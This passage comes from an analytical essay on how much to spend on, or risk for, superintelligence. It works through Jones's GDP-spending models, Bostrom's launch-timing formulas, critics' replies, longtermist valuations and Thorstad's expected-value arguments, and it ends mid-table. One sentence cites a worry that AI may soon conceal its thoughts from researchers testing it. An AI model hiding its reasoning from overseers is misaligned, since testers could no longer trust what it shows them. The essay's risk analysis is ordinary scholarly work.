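Since these values are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In 33.1% of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

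### The break-even risk

It makes sense to spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more than it gains. In a simplified form of Jones's condition, spending is worthwhile only if

effectiveness × years × removable share × risk × value of life > 1

At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. The left side is proportional to the risk and falls to 1 at the break-even probability, which is a third of 1%. At a risk of 0.1%, the left side is 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. Without the simplification, the break-even probability is lower, at 0.24%.

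All five terms are multiplied together, so halving the effectiveness of spending raises the break-even probability as much as halving the value of a life does. A government that is certain that the risk is 1% should still spend nothing if it can remove only a tenth of that risk instead of half.

But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost people about four times what they gain. GDP per person in the United States is about $86,000, so the spending would come to about $136,000 per person. By Jones's own estimate, eliminating a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, and this spending would remove only a third of the risk, a gain of about $33,000.

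The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. A period in the model lasts ten years, and people give up 15.8% of their income in each of them. But Jones measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so the formula counts ten years of sacrifice as one. Counting all ten makes the break-even ten times as high. The table shows how the break-even changes with the other assumptions, calculated from the unsimplified condition.

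| Assumption | Jones's best spending at a 1% risk, per year | Break-even risk, his condition | Break-even risk, every year counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.59% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.73% | 7.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.47% | 4.7% |
| The danger is 5 years away | 16.9% | 0.39% | 1.9% |
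| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.20% | 3.9% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.06% | 0.6% |

With every year counted, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero in every row but the last. At higher risks it is large, reaching 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade could therefore defend spending 15.8% of GDP a year without appealing to future generations. In the simulations, where the risk was at most 2%, the best amount would be zero in most runs.

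According to Gilson (2026), Jones was still saying in January 2026 that a 1% probability is enough to justify "economically large" action. That could be true only if safety spending works much better than his baseline assumes. If spending a tenth of a year's GDP had the effect he expects from spending a full year's, the break-even probability would return to 0.24%, and the best policy at a 1% risk would be to spend about 2% of GDP a year.

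### How well the spending has to work

Shulman and Thornley expect spending to reduce risk far more than Jones does. Their $400 billion is about 1.3% of a year's American GDP. On Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower a 1% risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of at least 0.1 points, more than 20 times as much. Part of the gap may come from their pandemic measures, which rely on better-understood technology. Jones also assumes that even the first dollars reduce risk only a little, although a field that has received very little money may still have some cheap and effective projects.

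Worldwide spending to reduce existential risk from AI was a little over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate in DT Next's *Future-proofing* (2025). In slides from August 2025, Jones drew a more modest conclusion than in his paper. He said it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. That would still be hundreds of times the 2024 estimate.

The value of a statistical life provides a simple way to test such proposals without Jones's assumptions about effectiveness. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years costs $1 trillion, so the benefits equal the cost if the spending lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. The table shows, without discounting, what share of the risk the spending would have to remove to break even.

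| Risk of extinction over ten years | $100 billion a year | $310 billion a year (1% of GDP) | $4.9 trillion a year (15.8% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 14% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | More than all of it |
| 0.1% | 29% | 91% | More than all of it |
| 0.01% | More than all of it | More than all of it | More than all of it |

At a 1% risk, spending $100 billion a year needs to remove only 3% of the danger to be worthwhile, which seems a reasonable bet. At 0.1% it needs to remove almost a third, and few people would be confident of that. The case for the modest program is therefore fairly strong at a risk of around 1% or more, even if only living people count.

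The economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a related paper, describes a scenario in which an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. Over 18 months, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received. The probability of permanently losing control of AI falls to 51% if it starts at 75%, and to 14% if it starts at 25%. The risk therefore falls by about a third or more, at a cost far below 15.8% of GDP. But the scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments about how productive safety research is, so it can't confirm them.

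Uncertainty about effectiveness may be easier to reduce than uncertainty about p(doom). A government could fund several kinds of safety research for a few years and check whether the resulting methods catch AI systems that researchers trained to misbehave. Success wouldn't prove that the methods work on superintelligence, but repeated failure would be a good reason not to spend $100 billion a year on them.

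### Is extinction just eight billion deaths?

Jones assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. The economists Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, and Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, question this. Someone might think extinction is worse than the sum because it also ends every culture and project that people care about. A few philosophers doubt that extinction is bad at all. Adding up the deaths is a moral assumption, but most people would probably accept it as a minimum.

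Chevalier checked Jones's value of a life against what the United States spends on stopping asteroids. She estimated that about $3 billion of spending had lowered the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points. That saves about 4,000 expected lives, which implies a value of $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses after allowing for aging. If Americans value a life at this lower amount when everyone is at risk, every break-even probability in this section should be about ten times higher.

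The low spending on asteroid defense probably doesn't reflect what the public thinks. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults said NASA should not work on asteroid defense. She suggests the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge and so puts little pressure on politicians to spend more. In that case the low spending is a mistake, and governments shouldn't repeat it with AI. But it suggests that a government won't spend several percent of GDP on AI safety just because a calculation supports it.

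Chevalier also notes that a country that makes AI safer protects everyone, including countries that pay nothing, so each government has a reason to let others pay. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so it would fail a cost-benefit test that counts only American benefits. But if several countries shared the cost, each could gain more than it paid. The break-even probability is therefore lower for a treaty that shares costs than for one country acting alone.

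### Safety spending is not a ban

Jones assumes that companies will build AI whatever happens. In his model, AI makes people's incomes grow rapidly, and mitigation costs only money and doesn't slow that growth. A ban, by contrast, would deprive people of the growth itself and any medical advances that came with it. Jones considers whether to build AI at all in a separate 2024 paper, where the answer depends heavily on whether AI would help people live longer.

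The two policies may be hard to separate in practice. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, saying that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically. His claim overlooks safety research that companies already do, but if he is even partly right, Jones's calculation leaves out much of the cost of mitigation.

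Jones's result that 15.8% of GDP is worth spending therefore doesn't show that a ban costing 15.8% of GDP is worth imposing. That would follow only if the ban removed the same amount of risk as the spending, and if its cost included the value of everything AI would have done for people alive today. A ban that lowered the risk of extinction by five percentage points would be worth up to $500,000 to each American, which may not be enough to compensate someone who expects AI to cure their cancer.

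## How the benefits of AI change the acceptable risk

Two people can agree that superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and still disagree about banning it, because a ban would also give up AI's benefits, which people value differently. If AI would make everyone much richer, the risk worth taking depends on how much the extra wealth would improve people's lives. If it would also cure most diseases, even a cautious person might accept a risk they would never take for money alone.

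### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

Charles Jones weighed these benefits in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper that later appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* (2024). In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but every year of using it carries a risk of extinction. Society has to choose how many years to use it. It should continue as long as

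v ≤ g ÷ δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the right side is 10. AI is then worth using until people are rich enough that v reaches 10.

The curvature of utility is how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. The stronger the curvature, the sooner a person would rather have more years of life than more goods. Economists measure curvature with a number, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. For any γ above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however rich the person becomes.

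| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption grows to | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Growth and yearly risk are the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from how much people value additional wealth. The 33% risk that someone with logarithmic utility would accept also depends on the yearly risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the condition falls to 5, which is already below 6, and society should stop at once whatever its γ. Jones says he made up both yearly risks for illustration.

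In his second model, the danger comes only at the moment people introduce AI, which either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for faster growth alone, for infinite wealth, and for faster growth with half the death rate.

| γ | Faster growth | Infinite wealth at once | Faster growth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
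| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In his 2025 slides, Jones summarizes the limit as 2% or less for a γ of 2 or 3, but in this model that is true only for a γ of 3.

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk because well-being has a ceiling. Jones's figures put the well-being of a year of life at 6 units today and the ceiling at 7. If people would otherwise never get any richer, going from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven (14%) chance of death. Ordinary growth would bring part of that gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to 7.1%. With exactly logarithmic utility, well-being has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt logarithmic utility for a decision of this kind.

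Three people who all put the risk at 10% can still disagree about whether to build AI. The first has a γ close to 1 and would build it for the sake of growth. The second has different values, with a γ of 2, and would not build it. The third also has a γ of 2 but would build it because they expect its medical advances to halve the death rate.

### Why longer lives change the answer

The limits in the last column are high because longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and that people discount the future by another 1% a year. Together these make the rest of a life worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% chance of death would cancel out that gain, which accounts for nearly all of the 26.5% in the last row.

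Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowers the discount rate so far that the future is worth the equivalent of 182 years without AI. With a γ of 3 and no medical gains, even infinite wealth then justifies a risk of at most 0.9%, because there is more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, the future becomes worth about 2,000 years and the limit rises to 91%. Part of that increase occurs because longer lives produce a larger population when birth rates stay the same. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

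The case for taking the risk depends heavily on a forecast of how much AI would reduce deaths. Jones argues that an AI able to raise economic growth to 10% would surely also find ways to reduce deaths. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether deaths would fall by a half or a twentieth. A government could try to get some of the medical benefit from narrower systems, which the draft treaty would still allow for specific uses.

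Curvature is harder to classify. Economists estimate it from how people save and how they choose between risky options, so it is partly a fact about people. Whether a government should use those estimates to decide on a gamble with everyone's life is a moral question.

### A planner who would refuse

Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who decides for humanity and cares only about total well-being. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without AI and could grow by up to 30% with it, but the AI may kill everyone as soon as it takes over. The table shows what the planner would accept with a discount rate of 3%. The last column instead covers an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only after some time.

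| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | If extinction is certain, it must be at least this far off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner consider a γ of 1.5 realistic. Their text gives the limit on acceptable risk at that value as 0.0028%, but the table behind it shows 0.0028, which is 0.28%. They conclude that the planner may refuse to develop AI at all if nobody can eliminate the risk, and that only unbounded utility (a γ of 1 or less) would change this conclusion. At a γ of 0.7, the planner would take any risk short of certain extinction.

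These limits are far lower than Jones's because people start out so well off. The figures in the table imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. With a γ of 2, they already have 99.998% of the well-being that any amount of wealth could bring, so AI can add almost nothing. If they consume 100 times the minimum instead, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.5% at a γ of 2 and about 6% at a γ of 1.5. A planner would still refuse a 10% risk but might accept a 3% risk, depending on γ.

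Growiec and Prettner's model also leaves out the possibility that AI lengthens people's lives. Jones's results show that longer lives can justify a large risk even when utility has a ceiling. Their conclusion therefore applies to an AI that makes people richer without making them live longer.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Nick Bostrom, for years a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, calculated in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people now alive could gain from launching superintelligence even at a very high risk of catastrophe. Other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for a heart patient whose disease will eventually be fatal without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within about a century unless medicine improves enormously.

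His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure aging, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

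(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. The table applies the same reasoning to other assumptions.

| If the launch succeeds | Highest risk at which it beats never launching | What the change depends on |
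|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives another 1,400 years | 97% | |
| Only a tenth of people do, and the rest live another 40 | 77% | Facts: who gets the treatment |
| Everyone lives another 60 years | 33% | Facts: how good the medicine is |
| Everyone lives another 60 years, each twice as good | 67% | Both: what life is like and how to value it |
| Everyone lives another 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | Values: how much distant years count |

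The 97% limit depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year, as the last row shows. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the limit by more than half, even though the medicine works just as well.

None of these limits is low enough to support a permanent ban at a 10% risk, if all that matters is the length and quality of life of people alive today. But few people propose a permanent ban. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, according to Bostrom. For a temporary halt, the question is how long to wait.

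### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. He also assumes that the yearly death rate before the launch is one in 40, or 2.5%, since this gives an average of 40 more years. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r, then after t years it is p₀ × e^(−rt), and life expectancy is highest if the launch happens at

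t = (1 ÷ r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁))

If the formula gives a negative value, it is best to launch immediately. The formula amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), whatever the initial risk was.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
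| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 21.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

In the column for a 50% risk, the wait is longest when researchers reduce the risk at a moderate rate. If they remove 90% of the risk each year, most of it is gone in under two years, and waiting longer gains little. If they remove only 1%, a year's delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point while 2.5% of people die. About half of those people would have died in a launch anyway, but the delay still does more harm than good. If they remove 10%, a year's delay initially lowers the risk by five points, which is easily worth the wait.

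In the second row, launching at a 32% risk of killing everyone maximizes life expectancy, even though waiting another few decades would bring the risk close to zero. This is because many of the people whose lives the calculation is meant to extend would die during the wait.

Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of waiting, at least for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population each year. A constant 2.5% gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the near future, because most people are young enough to survive the next decade. At Bostrom's rate, someone who puts the risk at 10% should want to wait only if safety work removes more than about 20% of the risk each year. The actual death rate lowers that threshold to 6%.

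The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Two people who both put the risk at 10% and count only people alive today could still disagree about a pause if one expects safety research to remove 3% of the risk each year and the other expects 30%.

### Discounting, quality of life and aversion to risk

Bostrom then adds three value judgments to the model. Their effects partly cancel out. Take a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, for which the basic model gives a wait of 9.4 years:

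- Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait to 11.3 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less.
- If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait shortens to 6.7 years.
- If people also value each additional year of life somewhat less than the one before, it lengthens again to about 8.4 years.

The last adjustment is also a curvature, but it applies to years of life instead of consumption. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. He sets the curvature at 0.26, based on studies of how patients value longer life. Someone with that curvature would take the gamble only if their chance of surviving were at least 60%. Many people would probably want much better odds.

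A better life after the launch shortens the best wait only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, the best wait in this example would be about 3.6 years, because people would badly want to reach it alive. Discounting the future favors a later launch if superintelligence only makes life longer, but an earlier one if it makes life far better, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

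### Pausing at the last stage

Safety research may go fastest when a dangerous system exists but nobody has released it, because researchers could then test the actual system and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that stage, followed by diminishing returns. In his more detailed models, the best plan often includes a pause of a few months or a few years just before release. In some, it also includes speeding up development to reach the pre-release stage sooner.

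He also considers tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. With such tests, developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. The tests he imagines are good at identifying terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

This is an argument for a temporary pause and against an early ban, but it depends on people being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom himself notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which limits how long it could pause alone. The plan also depends on researchers being able to study the finished system safely. If Geoffrey Irving is right that AI may soon be able to conceal its thoughts, the last stage could be the most dangerous time to gather evidence.

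Other medical advances would also change the schedule. If people were confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, they would lose less by waiting 50 years for superintelligence than they would by waiting ten years as things stand today.

### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose an 80-year-old has a 5% chance of dying this year and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. By Bostrom's formula, that person gains from a launch once the risk is below about 32%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence would give everyone, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another year.

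People who are poor or sick also have more to gain and less to lose. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about the poor, arguing that extra consumption is worth more to them. Many philosophers accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch than his other calculations do, since the people with the strongest claims are often the least able to wait.

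Bostrom considers one version of the argument that instead favors waiting much longer for superintelligence. Some people think that a life is complete at about 70, so dying earlier is a misfortune but living longer adds little. On that view, society should wait because the old have little to gain, while the young could lose a full life. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem unattractive mainly due to the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

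The argument from priority assumes that the poor would receive the treatments. Today's expensive medicines often take many years to reach them. A launch that exposed everyone to the risk of extinction but extended only rich people's lives would be hard to defend as a policy for the worst off.

### Critics and Bostrom's replies

In his paper, Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. He lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong, but also says that calls for one could do good, for example by attracting money to safety research. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the exclusion of future people "a kind of deniability clause". He worries that policymakers and AI executives will use the paper to justify racing ahead, while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one point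 of view. The paper's limits are stated clearly, including in its title, but readers could still easily mistake its slogan about moving swiftly for advice.

Critics in an online discussion of the paper argued that the choice of ethics determines the answer. If only living people matter and only AI can save them from death, they said, then of course those people should gamble on it. Bostrom replied that he considers this ethics only one part of a more plausible moral view. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any. That is right, and it limits what the calculations can show about public opinion. But the choice of ethics doesn't fully determine the answer, since the highest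 acceptable risk falls from 97% to 33% when only the effectiveness of the medicine changes.

Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. Other critics pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world to continue. Bostrom replies that such concerns work in both directions, since grandparents may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This reply addresses love for particular living people, but not the wish for humanity to continue.

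Another objection draws on a footnote in which Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected share of people killed. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the first model shows only which risks raise life expectancy, not which are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop. The critic responded that the later models have the same problem, since launching can be the better choice under them at a risk of 32%. The exchange shows that a limit on what may be done to people can matter more than their total years of life.

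Such limits apply to building AI as well as to banning it. People usually invoke them against a ban because it needs surveillance and perhaps force. But a company that launches superintelligence also imposes a risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it and, unlike surgery patients, can't refuse. Häggström considers unanimous consent too much to ask, but wants the approval of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

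Several critics raised the factual objection that Bostrom gave too little attention to other ways of extending life, such as research on aging or cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. He agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer, but said that research on aging has been slow and that very few people sign up for cryonics. If people could expect to live another 200 years without superintelligence, the best wait in the example with a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress would be 24 years instead of nine.

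Failure could also be worse than death. One critic feared that a partly successful attempt to control AI would leave a few powerful people permanently in command of everyone else. In Bostrom's formula, every failure means immediate death. If half of all failures instead left people alive for 1,400 years, with each year as bad as an ordinary year is good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 65%.

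Even a modest concern for later generations would delay the launch. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, life expectancy is highest with a launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. People willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations could wait almost 22 years, by which time the risk would be 16%.

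## What changes when future generations count

Nick Bostrom left future generations out of his calculations about when to launch superintelligence. In a 2013 paper, he had made them the main reason to prevent extinction. He imagined that humanity never leaves Earth, stays at one billion people and lasts another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that comes to 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected hundred million lives.

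This calculation depends on the strong moral premise that a happy life in the distant future counts as much as one today, and that it is a loss if that life never begins. People with a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, reject the second part because people who are never born aren't deprived of anything.

Other estimates of how many people could live in the future are larger. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, compares Bostrom's figure with several from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who multiply the number of people a region could support by the time humanity might live there. The last column of the table below applies some of these figures to the ten-year policy from the first worked example, which removes a hundredth of the risk and results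 in the loss of three million lives.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Risk of extinction at which the policy breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 3.75% |
| Ten billion people per century on Earth, for a million years | 10^14 | 1 in 330,000 |
| One billion people per century on Earth, for a billion years | 10^16 | 1 in 33 million |
| People throughout the Milky Way | 10^36 | 1 in 3 × 10^27 |

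In the last three rows, it makes no difference whether the risk is 12% or 0.12%. Even at 0.12%, the benefit in the second row is 400 times the cost.

The probability still matters if a policy could backfire. The ban in an earlier example halved the risk from AI but added two percentage points of risk from other sources. If the AI risk started at 2%, the ban raised the total risk by one percentage point. Counting 10^16 future lives makes adopting that ban more than a million times worse. A longtermist can ignore almost any sacrifice by people alive today, but has to be right about whether a ban lowers the total risk, which can depend on how high the AI risk was to begin with.

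### Does longtermism demand too much?

With 10^16 lives at stake, the argument would justify a policy that killed half of all living people if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.00004 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say the argument "overshoots". Nobody is proposing such a policy, but they think a government that followed the argument would impose heavy burdens in practice. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from research with even a very small risk. It could build sealed colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would never leave and would train to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks. They conclude that no democratic government could sustain these measures, because it would lose the support of most citizens.

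They also think longtermists would gain little from it. Many of the best ways to prevent extinction already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each further measure achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads widely, and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity, so the risk of extinction is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

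This is less convincing for AI than for pandemics. If safety research does not work on superintelligence, a ban might remove far more risk than all the cheaper measures combined. A government that used only the cost-benefit test could leave most of the risk in place.

Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, denies that longtermism has to demand extreme sacrifices. Someone can believe that people matter equally wherever they live and still deny that a state may demand unlimited sacrifices to help foreigners. Ord thinks the same applies to people in other centuries. A longtermist can accept limits on what a government may force on its citizens, or give some weight to other moral views. Ord adds that many people would think it especially bad to be the generation that ended a chain of 10,000 generations, even without a calculation that multiplies by 10^16. His own proposals are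 modest. The world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on preventing existential catastrophes, and he suggests raising this a hundredfold, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

One of the pair replied that they were criticizing only the best-known argument, which appeals to the vast number of future lives. Arguments like Ord's may not justify too much, but a government can't use them to work out how much risk a billion dollars has to remove to be well spent.

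Ord's reply succeeds as a defense of longtermism, but it doesn't help the case for extreme policies. The limits he describes apply to what a state may impose, which is the subject of premise 7. If they rule out cutting pensions to build bunkers, they may also rule out bombing a data center.

Public opinion could also change. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people thought human extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

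### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Expected value gives strange results when the probability is tiny and the possible benefit is vast. Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or take a 1-in-10^18 chance that humanity fills the Milky Way with 10^36 lives. The gamble has an expected value of 10^18 lives, a trillion times that of the certain rescue, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call the willingness to choose such gambles fanaticism.

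One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad mentions proposed cutoffs of about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 5 in 10^16 from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any sensible cutoff would rule out work on existential risk. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, when their risk of dying is about one in a million, and nobody considers that fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 or more. With 10^14 lives at stake, that works out at a dollar or less per life.

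These cutoffs apply to the chance that the policy makes a difference, not to p(doom), which is far above all three even at 1%. A treaty that lowered the risk from 10% to 9% would have a 1-in-100 chance of saving humanity, which a government could not ignore under any of the cutoffs. But by Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, an individual donor's gift of $1,000 has about a 1-in-100-billion chance of averting the catastrophe, which Condorcet and Borel would ignore.

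The problem can return for governments if most of the value comes from an unlikely future. If humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of settling the galaxy, a treaty that lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point has a 1-in-100-million chance of making that happen. A government that used Borel's cutoff would ignore that chance, but it would still count the 80 million expected lives saved among people alive today, as well as the lives of the next few generations.

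### Why a high risk can lower the stakes

Estimates such as 10^16 lives assume that humanity survives long enough for those people to be born. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts the longtermists' values and questions only this assumption. Suppose that each century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on, so the expected value of the whole future is

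v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v ÷ r, which includes this century and everything expected after it. The value of the policy is therefore

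f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving the risk of catastrophe is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is higher, the policy removes more of it but protects a shorter future, and these two effects cancel out. If the policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, d, a higher starting risk makes it less valuable. It is then worth d × v ÷ r, where v is the value of a century of human life and r is the starting risk.

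| Risk per century | Expected centuries ahead | Value of halving this century's risk | Value of lowering it by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.5v | 0.05v |
| 2% | 49 | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5v | 1v, which removes all of it |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.5v | Impossible, and removing all of it is worth 1v |

If each century has ten billion people, a policy that removes a hundredth of this century's risk is worth 100 million lives. If that risk is 10%, the policy saves an expected eight million people who are alive today. Counting future generations therefore makes it about 12 times as valuable. This could change a government's decision, but it would not justify unlimited sacrifices.

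Thorstad gets similar results if later centuries are better than earlier ones. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5v if the risk is 20% and almost 50,000v if it is 0.2%. He also finds that, with constant value and a 20% risk, a policy that removes a tenth of the risk in every future century is worth only about 0.56v.

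### Will the danger pass?

People with a high p(doom) can avoid this conclusion if they think the danger is temporary, because the future in Thorstad's model is shortened by the risk in later centuries. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century, surviving this century is worth 1,000v. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 10v, 200 times as much as if the risk stayed at 20%.

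Philosophers use the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils" for the hypothesis that the danger will end soon and the risk afterwards will be very low. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk, depending on how long the danger lasts.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
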